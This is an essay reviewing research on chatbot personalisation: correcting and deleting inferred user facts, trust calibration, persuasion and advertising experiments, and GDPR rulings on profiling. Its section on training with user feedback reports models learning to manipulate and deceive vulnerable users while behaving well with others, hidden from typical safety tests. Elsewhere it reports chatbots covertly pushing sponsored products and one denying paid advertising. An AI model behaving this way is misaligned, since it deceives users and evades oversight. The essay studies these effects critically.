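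Plain-language instructions can be even less predictable. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) studied people who use language models to score records such as patient notes and job applications. These scores are about other people's records, but they are similarly hard to change. In a first experiment with 12 practitioners, small changes to the scoring instructions shifted scores that nobody had meant to change, and sometimes scores moved when the instructions hadn't changed. To address this, the researchers built Attune, a system that turns each correction into a fixed rule and applies it when scoring the records again. A chatbot could similarly treat "never shorten safety warnings" as a fixed rule and check each draft against it.

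Even an accurate profile doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, human judges picked the facts about a user that were relevant to a request. Five models then wrote tailored answers using those facts, and the judges rated 54.6% of these answers no better than an untailored one. When the models selected the facts, they marked 40 to 60% as relevant, while the judges marked about 20%. The judges were rating answers for strangers, so the users might have disagreed. Still, a user who carefully corrects her profile may mostly need a way to tell the chatbot to use less of it.

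### Deleted facts can come back

A fact can survive deletion in places the user doesn't think to look. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that a chatbot's later replies often refer to what the user said. If she deletes the message that gives her location, a restaurant suggestion further down may still reveal it. Deleting the whole conversation would remove the location, but also everything she wanted to keep.

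Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, measured how much can survive. They wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations, each with one or more messages that stated the secret and others that together implied it. Let D be the messages that state the secret and X the messages that the system deletes. Each S is a smallest group of other messages from which a reader could work the secret out. The system has forgotten the secret when

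D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

In words, the system must delete every message that states the secret and at least one message from every group that implies it.

Suppose Alice tells a chatbot that she has diabetes and later asks it to forget this. Three other messages remain. One mentions her monthly appointments at a clinic on Hill Street. The other two, a leaflet and a colleague's email, both say that the clinic treats only diabetes. Deleting the leaflet isn't enough, because the chatbot can still infer her condition from the appointments and the email. Deleting the message about appointments prevents it from making that inference with either the leaflet or the email.

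The researchers tested five memory designs with four language models. In the simplest design, the assistant could answer 91 to 95% of questions about the secrets before any messages were deleted. After the researchers deleted the messages that stated the secrets, it could still answer 57 to 60%. Part of that drop occurred because the assistant's search missed evidence that was still there. When given the surviving evidence directly, the models recovered 85 to 99% of the secrets across the five designs.

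A more thorough clean-up helped but still left 39 to 76% of the secrets recoverable. The system searched for 20 related messages, and a language model chose ten more to delete. Ten deletions should have been enough, since breaking every route never required more than five. Secrets that depended on a chain of relationships were especially hard to remove. For example, a contract names a company, an official filing names its owner, and a dinner booking names the owner's wife. None of these looks like the secret, so a search for similar messages misses them.

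Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to leave such a trail, so their figures don't show how often a real user's deleted facts are recoverable. Still, the results show that asking a chatbot about a deleted fact is a poor test of whether it has forgotten it. In their tests, a partial remedy was to let the system choose its ten deletions from a wider set of messages, which worked better than deleting all 20 original candidates.

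*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) covers another place where facts can survive deletion, the memory that the network computes from a conversation. Removing a line from the conversation a user can read doesn't automatically remove it from that memory. The proposed design records which parts of the memory came from each exchange, so that a deletion request can exclude them. An auditor can then run the model on the same conversation without that exchange and compare the results. Few users would do this themselves, but a regulator or an outside tester could.

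### One correction can change several guesses

TalkTuner gives each attribute its own control, as if the network stored them separately. Chen and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. Holmov and colleagues' results suggest it is often wrong, because changing one of Llama's inferences about a user could change others. Someone who corrects her age on a dashboard could therefore unknowingly change the chatbot's estimate of her income.

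TalkTuner uses one set of probes to display the guesses about the user and a separately trained set to change them, because the second set steered the answers more reliably. The control therefore doesn't act directly on the displayed quantity.

One reply is to let users test the effect themselves. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes an interface called Latent Mirror, in which a user could suppress one of the model's assumptions about her and compare the answers before and after. She could then spot an unwanted change in that answer, but not one that appears only when she asks about something else, so the interface should also show which other assumptions changed. Latent Mirror is only a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that ordinary users could interpret such comparisons.

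### Who has to do the correcting

If a system is wrong about some groups more often, people in those groups have more to correct. TalkTuner misread women more often than men, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models sometimes held on to a stereotype after users had stated their race or gender. Correcting the system can also be unpleasant. A participant in Chen and colleagues' study pointed out that a person with little money might not enjoy clicking a button to tell the chatbot so.

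Mistakes may hurt more when the chatbot acts as a companion. *Relic and Gumi* (2026), which describes the design of a companion chatbot, warns that users can experience a wrong memory as a failure to recognise them. It adds that a correct memory brought up at the wrong moment can feel invasive, and no correction tool can fix that.

Most people won't spend much time on corrections. In a field trial of the first version of the Sydney teaching program, 29% of 113 registered students explored how it adapted to them, and only about a quarter of those checked what it had added or left out. Monteiro and colleagues accept that asking permission for every use of every inference could become a burden. They suggest stricter defaults, which users could relax, for sensitive categories such as relationships.

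Making fewer mistakes in the first place would be better still. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* found that over half of the doubtful claims models extracted about users were overgeneralisations, such as inferring from a single translation request that someone was learning French. The researchers trained a small classifier to flag claims that the conversation didn't support, and the model then revised them. In a test with 250 claims, the share that human judges accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. This check requires no effort from the user and should help most where models make unsupported claims most often, provided that the judges who trained the classifier didn't share the models' stereotypes.

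### When visible controls inspire too much confidence

People may trust a system more just because it shows them something technical. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), people designed chatbots for emotional support. Some of them saw a diagram, computed from the network's activations, that predicted how empathetic, flattering or toxic their chatbot would be. The diagram significantly increased their trust but didn't change how they revised their designs, even though participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse.

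*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) is more encouraging. Participants rated six of a chatbot's traits before and after chatting with it for ten minutes. Those who saw a display of its internal activity became better at judging how its behaviour drifted. A control group did the same two sessions without the display, so practice can't explain the difference. Both experiments displayed the chatbot's own traits, though, so a display of its guesses about the user might affect trust differently.

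Controls can also create untested expectations. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment expected all three steerable chatbots to remember their preferences for future use better than the ordinary one, but the experiment did not test whether they would. Deletion carries the same risk, since a chatbot that no longer mentions a fact appears to have forgotten it, whether or not it has. The best safeguard is to test each control by measuring how often a correction changes the answers it should and leaves the others alone. Operators could publish those rates next to the settings.

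Some guesses shouldn't change just because the user says so. A 15-year-old could set her age to "adult", and the teenager recovering from anorexia could delete the note that stops a chatbot from giving her a calorie plan. These risks are a good reason to limit editing, but a weak reason to hide the guess altogether. *Relic and Gumi* extends scrutability to safety signals by giving each one a stated source, scope and visibility. An operator could also let users add to a safety note they can't erase, so the crime novelist could record that her questions about poison were for a book.

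## What tailoring does to trust, reliance and persuasion

A user who can see and correct a chatbot's guesses about her still has to decide how far to rely on its answers. Ideally, her trust would be calibrated to the system's reliability. If a chatbot is right about recipes 95% of the time and about tax 60% of the time, a user with calibrated trust follows its recipes and checks its tax advice. This saves her the effort of checking everything and makes her less likely to file a wrong tax return than if she checked nothing.

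Higher trust is therefore not a good result in itself. A questionnaire can measure how much people trust a chatbot, but not whether that trust is warranted. To test that, researchers need to give people advice of known quality and measure how much of the good advice and how much of the bad advice they accept.

Tailoring can make trust better or worse calibrated. A chatbot that takes account of a user's stomach ulcer gives her better advice about painkillers, and she is right to trust that advice more. But tailoring can also make an answer seem attentive without improving it. Some TalkTuner users trusted the chatbot more when its inferences about them were accurate, although a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give them incorrect tax advice.

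### Feeling understood

People can feel that a chatbot knows them even when it has almost no information about them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They steered Llama 3.1 70B to be warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal. The researchers also randomized whether the chatbot could draw on a participant's earlier chats.

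The warm versions raised people's sense of being understood by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the cold versions. Ratings of helpfulness differed by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions also seemed 13 points more personalised.

Real memory had less effect. Participants could easily tell whether their chatbot had it, but it made no detectable difference to their wellbeing or to how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot. It did slightly shift their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend, by 3 points. Participants rated helpfulness themselves, so the trial can't show whether the warm chatbots gave worse advice. But since warmth alone can make a chatbot seem more helpful, that impression is poor evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

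*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar confusion when comparing ways of tailoring. Its participants were 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama 3.1 side by side, without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary model. The second had further training on the pooled ratings of everyone in the earlier study, and the third had similar training plus a component that learned each person's preferences. The fourth was an ordinary model with a description of the person in its prompt, which is how most products tailor their answers.

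| Version | How often people preferred its first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Training on people's pooled ratings helped, but learning each individual's preferences added only about 1.5 points out of 100. The version with a personal description did worse than the ordinary model, largely because it wrote shorter answers and people preferred longer ones. That result may not carry over to commercial chatbots, which use much larger models and different instructions.

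Participants also chose which first answer felt most personalised. The four versions came out in the same order, so people thought the version with their own description in its prompt was the least personalised. In 79% of trials, the answer that felt most personalised was also the one they liked best. People seem to judge how personalised an answer is partly by how much they like it.

People's preferences were a mixed guide to quality. An AI judge scored the two versions trained on ratings half a point higher for sycophancy than the others on a ten-point scale, and found them more inclined to act like a friend. People gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait, even after the researchers controlled for answer length. But they favored specific, concrete content about twice as strongly as sycophancy.

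People also found tailoring more acceptable when it used preferences they had stated or ratings they had given (an average score of 74 out of 100) than when it inferred what they wanted from things like their demographics, chat history or psychological traits (53).

### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct test of how tailoring affects reliance. They randomly assigned 992 participants to three groups, and everyone talked to a chatbot about relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries, for 15 to 20 minutes a day. In the survey group, the chatbot had a summary of each person's survey answers. In the memory group, it had a summary of their earlier conversations. In the control group, it started afresh each day.

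The researchers report many differences as d, the gap between two groups divided by a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Participants noticed the tailoring, since both tailored groups rated their chatbot as much more personalised than the control group did (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the survey), but the tailoring didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness rose over the five days in every group, and the groups' averages were almost identical (4.22, 4.18 and 4.16). Ratings of competence and usefulness also rose at about the same rate in every group.

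On the last day, participants had to suggest alternative uses for a household item. The chatbot offered ideas, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ones. Neither tailored group accepted significantly more impossible ideas than the control group, but the memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible ideas on average than the control group (d = 0.17, p = 0.027).

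Accepting more plausible ideas but no more impossible ones would suggest better calibrated trust. But the result for plausible ideas comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the estimate for impossible ideas is too imprecise to rule out an increase of half an idea there as well. Memory may just have made people a little more willing to accept anything the chatbot suggested.

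After the first session, both tailored groups were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice (d = −0.35 for memory and −0.41 for the survey). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got to know it. This can't explain the result in the memory group, because that group's chatbot had nothing stored on the first day. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that, unlike the control chatbot, both tailored chatbots had instructions on how to personalise their answers. Those instructions may have made the advice less appealing even when there was nothing to personalise with. Willingness to take the advice then rose in every group, and by the fifth day the gap between the survey group and the control group had shrunk by about half.

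People may also have told the chatbot more when it remembered them. The number of personal details in participants' messages rose faster in the memory group than in the control group. Over the five days, it averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.052). Yet the memory group didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate. If this exploratory result holds up, a chatbot with memory could lead users to share more of the personal details it relies on without their noticing.

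The experiment covered only facts that people had stated, and the system prompts instructed the chatbot to use those facts without speculating further. Remembering that a user quarrelled with a sister is very different from inferring that the user is lonely, and Monteiro and colleagues found that people were least comfortable with inferences that surprised them. Akbulut and colleagues' results therefore offer little reassurance about implicit personalisation.

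The control chatbot could also adapt to what people wrote during a session, so the experiment measured what a stored profile or memory adds to an ordinary conversation that already involves some tailoring. The same is true of several experiments on persuasion.

### How much tailoring adds to persuasion

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model write messages for particular kinds of people, including an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants rated the messages and filled in a personality questionnaire. More extraverted people tended to prefer the extraverted ads, and the researchers found a similar match for openness to experience but not for agreeableness. The matching worked about as well when the researchers told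 people that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities.

In a preregistered experiment, 320 people each saw one iPhone ad and one political speech. They gave higher ratings to messages that matched their personality or politics, but the match had no significant effect on how much they said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found that people rated real Facebook ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their level of openness.

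In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured how debates changed people's opinions. Each of 900 Americans spent about ten minutes arguing an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents had six facts about the person they were debating, including age, education and political affiliation.

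The most quoted result is that GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of moving people towards its side. That figure compares it with a human opponent who had no such facts, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating an AI. GPT-4 without the facts had 22% higher odds than the human, a difference that could be chance. Dividing one by the other, using the more exact figures of 81.2% and 21.9%, gives

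1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The personal facts therefore raised GPT-4's own odds by about 49%. The effect is sizeable but only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04).

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger project and found a much weaker effect. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models had the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and some tailoring methods also used nine facts about the person, such as age and party. Tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

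Other techniques mattered more. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The most persuasive techniques also made the models' claims less accurate. People therefore changed their minds more in response to less reliable information, which is the opposite of calibrated trust.

| Experiment | What the message was tailored to | What it was compared with | Main outcome | Effect of tailoring |
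|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Personality, motivation or moral outlook | Mostly messages for a different kind of person | Ratings of the message | Higher ratings for some traits |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | The same AI without those facts | Agreement after a debate | About 49% higher odds |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Starting opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine more facts | Similar AI without that information | Change of opinion | 0.43 points out of 100 |

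### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. An ad written for an introvert may put off an extravert, so comparing matched ads with mismatched ones makes tailoring look more effective than comparing matched ads with untailored ones.

It also matters which outcome a study measures, because someone can rate a speech as persuasive without changing her mind. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made this point in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, defending their earlier experiment, in which tailoring political messages to ten demographic attributes made no detectable difference. They had measured people's attitudes, while several of the studies cited against them had not.

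Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that demographics are too crude and that rich psychological information would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts replied that demographics strongly shape political views and that campaigns can actually get demographic data. Neither side has settled the matter. But in the 2025 experiments, some models were given each person's own explanation of what they thought and why. Using these explanations still added less than a point, though they seem at least as useful for changing someone's mind as a personality score.

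The 81% figure is also less precise than the 0.43-point estimate, which comes from a far larger sample. The debates included only about 150 conversations for each type of opponent, and the 81% figure has a confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

Another reason may be that a chatbot learns about people as it talks to them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, people could explain their views, so a model without a profile could still respond to their reasons, which a printed ad can't do. In the debates, people often had to argue for a side they didn't believe in, so GPT-4 would have learned less about their real views from the conversation, and the six facts would have added more. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for much of the pattern.

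The best current estimate is that giving an AI a profile of the user makes it slightly more persuasive, on average, in political conversations. The total effect of tailoring could be larger, because ordinary conversation already involves a lot of tailoring even without a profile.

### Advertising inside an answer

An operator may not need a profile to steer people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book with either a search engine or one of five leading chatbots. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

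| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

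Among people whose chatbot openly pushed sponsored books without labels, only 22% noticed any bias. Labels doubled the detection score, which is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if the person noticed no bias. But the labels did not significantly reduce the number of people who picked a sponsored book.

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but instructing the chatbots to persuade had a large effect. That instruction works much like the hidden sponsorship weight in the cyclist's example. The chatbots used tailoring as one method, relating sponsored books to the reader far more often than other books, and they persuaded more people in conversations where they did this more. Raising doubts about the other books and describing them in flat, unappealing terms were both more strongly associated with success than tailoring was.

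These associations don't prove which tactic worked, because the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation. The stakes were also low. About a third of people in every group kept their book rather than take a dollar, so those who had been steered seemed to value their choice as much as everyone else did. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5% of participants in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the dollar. The steering might be stronger if an advertiser matched products to users instead of picking them at random.

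In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that matched ads to people. It inferred each user's demographics, interests and personality from the conversation, picked a product that suited the topic and mentioned it in its reply. They randomly assigned 179 Americans to a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or ads marked by a small "Sponsored" link, using either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Participants, who thought the experiment was about chatbots' personalities, spent about half an hour on tasks such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter.

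The researchers report that 49% of people in the labelled groups did not notice any ads, but in their detailed results this figure refers to the "Sponsored" link. Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions rather than advertising. One participant thought the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy.

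People rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than with no ads, and some mistook the ad links for sources. Ratings fell when the ads were labelled. Only four people clicked on the link explaining why they had seen an ad. About 18 asked the chatbot about the ads instead, and one complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. In another case, the chatbot added a recommendation for the design tool Canva to a teacher's cover letter, so the teacher would have been advertising Canva to an employer.

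No group in the experiment saw ads that ignored the user's profile, so it can't show how much of the effect came from tailoring. The experiment also put an ad in every reply where one was remotely relevant. A commercial chatbot might advertise less often, making its ads less irritating but harder to notice.

OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT to users' conversations but has promised that the ads won't affect the answers. According to *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), Meta has begun using people's interactions with its AI tools to customise the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks Meta's assistant about insomnia could see a mattress ad in a different app, with nothing to show that it is connected to the conversation.

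The experiment with books suggests that OpenAI's promise covers the most important point, because a chatbot that argued for a product was far more effective than one that only placed it first. Users would struggle to tell if a company broke such a promise, because most people in the experiment could not identify what the chatbot was promoting, even with a warning and labels.

### When training rewards manipulation

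A chatbot trained on user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, may learn to manipulate people without being told to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested this by training models to earn approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

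This too is tailoring, and a safety test with typical users would find nothing wrong.

The experiment is two years old, and published follow-ups with current chatbots are hard to find. It also used simulated users, which limits what it can show. They may be easier or harder to manipulate than real users, and their vulnerability may be easier to spot. *PRISM-X* shows how much simulated users can differ from real ones. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, and it picked the person's favourite of the four models only 32% to 40% of the time, depending on how much information it had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and people's own ratings agreed with their rankings 69% of the time.

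Training on real people's ratings made the *PRISM-X* models more sycophantic. This result is much milder, and the researchers did not test whether the models flattered susceptible people more than others. But it shows that real ratings can also reward behaviour that doesn't serve the user.

### What a small average can hide

An average effect near zero is compatible with large effects on a few people. Suppose that tailoring moves 2% of people by 20 points and leaves everyone else's opinion unchanged. The average effect is

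0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.4 points

Hackenburg and colleagues found almost exactly this. Their average would be the same if tailoring had moved everyone by 0.4 points, which would matter much less to any one person.

If tailoring never pushes anyone the other way, the average effect limits how many people it can have moved a lot. With an average of at most 0.64 points, the top of the confidence interval, no more than 3.2% of people can have moved by 20 points or more (0.64 / 20). A large effect on most people is therefore very unlikely, but 3.2% of a million users is 32,000 people. This limit doesn't hold if tailoring puts some people off, because their reactions would cancel out larger effects on others.

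Smaller experiments are even less likely to detect an effect on a vulnerable minority. Akbulut and colleagues had about 330 people in each group, so 2% would be six or seven people. They designed the experiment to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, but if a chatbot's memory made 2% of users feel two standard deviations closer to it, the average would rise by only 0.04. Their finding that tailoring did not increase closeness is good evidence about typical users over five days, but almost no evidence about someone who is isolated or in crisis and talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

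In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues tracked how much each person liked the chatbot and how sad they felt when conversations ended. For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers consider an early sign of dependence. This pattern is not a diagnosis, and the 23% may include people whose feelings hardly changed, because the researchers sorted everyone into one of four patterns.

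The comparison between groups is more informative. The researchers calculated the number needed to harm, which is how many people have to use one version of a chatbot instead of another for one more person to show the pattern. It was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, and 11 for warm chatbots that discussed emotional topics compared with cold ones that discussed politics. These results are about warmth and subject matter, but the same method would work for tailoring. Researchers could also recruit enough people from groups they have reason to worry about, such as teenagers with eating disorders, though doing this ethically would require strong safeguards.

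Averages can hide benefits in the same way. If considering users' histories spares one person in a thousand from a dangerous diet plan, the average helpfulness rating will barely change, and the other 999 may notice only that the chatbot seems to know a lot about them.

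## What the law requires of inferred profiles and scores

Even if tailoring has a small average effect, a person it has harmed needs to find out what the system assumed about her and get it changed. Her legal right to do so depends on where she lives and what form the assumption took. The chatbot may have saved it as a memory, computed it as a score and discarded it seconds later, or held it only in the network's activations. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules with files and credit scores in mind, so the rules fit saved memories much better than activations.

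### What counts as profiling

The GDPR defines profiling as "any form of automated processing" that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health, finances, interests or behaviour. The result doesn't have to be stored, so an urgency score used for only one answer counts as profiling, as does a saved conclusion that a user may have a recurring illness.

It is harder to say whether the network's own inferences count as profiling. A chatbot that recommends films about Black families after a mention of Kwanzaa may have inferred the user's race or merely followed the topic. On a narrow reading of the GDPR's definition, only inferring the user's race is profiling. On a broader reading, both are, because any tailored recommendation predicts what the user would like, and personal preferences are on the GDPR's list. The broader reading seems closer to the definition's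 words "any form", but no court appears to have ruled on this.

Loomba and Leong make a practical distinction between the data an application saves about a user and the trained network itself. The saved data usually sits in a database that the operator can search, so the ordinary duties to provide, correct and delete data apply to it. Those duties are harder to apply to a trained network because it is much more opaque.

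### Access, correction and objection

A user in the EU can ask the operator for a copy of her data. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 15*, a summary of the provision, the reply must also cover the purposes of the processing, who has received the data, how long the operator will keep it, where it came from, and any automated decisions. Operators normally have one month to answer. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study used this right to get their ChatGPT memories.

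The right of access covers the data an operator holds when the request arrives. If a system computed a distress score on Monday and deleted it on Tuesday, a request on Wednesday won't produce it. The GDPR also requires companies not to keep personal data longer than they need it, so an operator that deletes scores quickly complies with that rule, even though the user then has nothing to inspect.

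Users can also have wrong data corrected. As Loomba and Leong point out, the GDPR requires data to be accurate and up to date, so a false note that someone has got over her gluten allergy is a legal problem for the operator. A guess is harder to correct. If a system records a 70% chance that Alice has a recurring illness, and she doesn't have one, the operator could argue that the record is accurate because the system did estimate 70%. Even then, Article 16 lets people complete their data with a statement of their own, so Alice could add that she had food poisoning.

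The right to object (Article 21) depends on the operator's legal justification for using the data. If the operator relies on its own "legitimate interests", Alice can object to the profiling, and the operator must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If it relies on her consent, she can withdraw it instead. If she objects to direct marketing, the operator must always stop it, along with any profiling done for it.

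### When ordinary remarks reveal sensitive facts

The GDPR prohibits using special-category data, such as information about health, unless an exception applies. For a consumer chatbot, the most realistic exception is the user's explicit consent. If an inferred illness counts as health data, the provider would therefore probably need that consent to use it.

The leading case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law that required people who ran publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. Readers could often deduce the person's sexual orientation from the partner's name, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU held that publishing data from which people can deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category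 data.

The GDPR covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The Court rejected the reading that health data needs a more direct link, partly because the GDPR defines health data to include information that reveals a person's state of health. The Court's reasoning therefore applies to a chatbot that infers an illness from requests for sick-leave emails. Nissenbaum takes a similar view of inferred medical facts.

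The Court went further in a 2023 case about Meta, holding that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for somebody else. A wrong inference about someone's health is therefore no safer legally than a correct one.

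Taken literally, these rulings would cover an enormous number of ordinary chats, since most people's messages eventually reveal something about their health, beliefs or relationships. An operator could reply that a category this broad loses its purpose, and that the rule should apply only when a system draws the sensitive conclusion. This limit would be sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement that the company's aim doesn't matter.

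### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. A case must meet three conditions:

- there is a decision
- the decision rests solely on automated processing
- it has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way

In its *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU (2023) read Article 22 of the GDPR as a general ban on fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The ban applies even if the person never invokes it. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

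SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave her without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

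The Court of Justice treated the credit score itself as the decision, provided that it plays "a determining role" in what the lender does. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The ruling matters for chatbots because companies often build them from several parts. One model may estimate the user's age or risk of self-harm, and another may write the answer. If the first model's score practically determines what the second one does, an operator can't escape Article 22 by calling the score background information. Deleting the score afterwards makes no difference either, because the ban concerns the decision and its effects. Those effects must be significant, so the ban doesn't cover the cyclist's urgency score, which determines which repair instructions she gets.

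### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

When Article 22 applies, people also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU set out what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which evidently wasn't the score that had led to the refusal.

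The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula or a description of every step wouldn't satisfy this right, because most people would understand neither. The explanation has to show her which of her data the system used. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. It also held that a company must explain its system even if it is complex, which may be difficult for companies that run large neural networks.

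Under the words "actually applied", an operator cannot take the common shortcut of asking its chatbot why it gave certain advice and forwarding the reply, because a model's own account is weak evidence of what influenced it. Comparing the chatbot's answers with and without a piece of personal information would come much closer to what the Court described.

Dun & Bradstreet had also refused to say more, claiming that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The Court also held that Austria could not apply a rule that normally let companies refuse access if providing it would compromise a trade secret.

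### Whether a tailored answer is significant enough

Most tailored answers meet the first two conditions of Article 22 fairly easily. The Court reads "decision" broadly, and no human takes part when a chatbot replies. The third condition excludes most of them. Guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 look at whether a decision strongly affects a person's circumstances or choices, has a lasting impact, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. Applied to cases like those in earlier sections, they might give these results:

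| What the system does | Is the effect significant? |
|---|---|
| Gives a cyclist shorter instructions | No |
| Suggests asking for a salary $400 lower | Probably not, since the gap is small and she can ask for more |
| Keeps showing loan ads to someone it takes to be short of money | Possibly, and the guidelines discuss a very similar case |
| Restricts an adult's account after a wrong age prediction | Arguably, because the restrictions last until she proves her age |
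| Gives a novelist guarded answers because of a mistaken safety summary | Arguably, if they go on for long enough to affect her work |
| Rejects an online loan application without human involvement | Yes, and the GDPR itself gives this example |

An operator could object that a chatbot only advises and the user decides. *SCHUFA* weakens this argument a little, because the lender also made the final decision there and the court still treated the score as a decision. But the lender was deciding about someone else, whereas a person who follows bad advice has made her own choice. The case for applying Article 22 would be stronger with evidence that users of a particular service follow its advice almost automatically. For now, ordinary advice probably falls outside Article 22, while decisions about who may use a service or feature are more likely to fall within it.

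Article 22 doesn't distinguish between good and bad effects, so it can restrict tailoring meant to protect the user. Withholding a calorie plan from the 17-year-old with a history of anorexia could affect her health considerably. If the effect is significant, the operator may base the decision on health data only with her explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The strictest rule is therefore more likely to apply when the case for protecting someone is stronger. An operator could ask for consent when users turn memory on, but someone who later has a crisis may have refused.

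### Changes under negotiation

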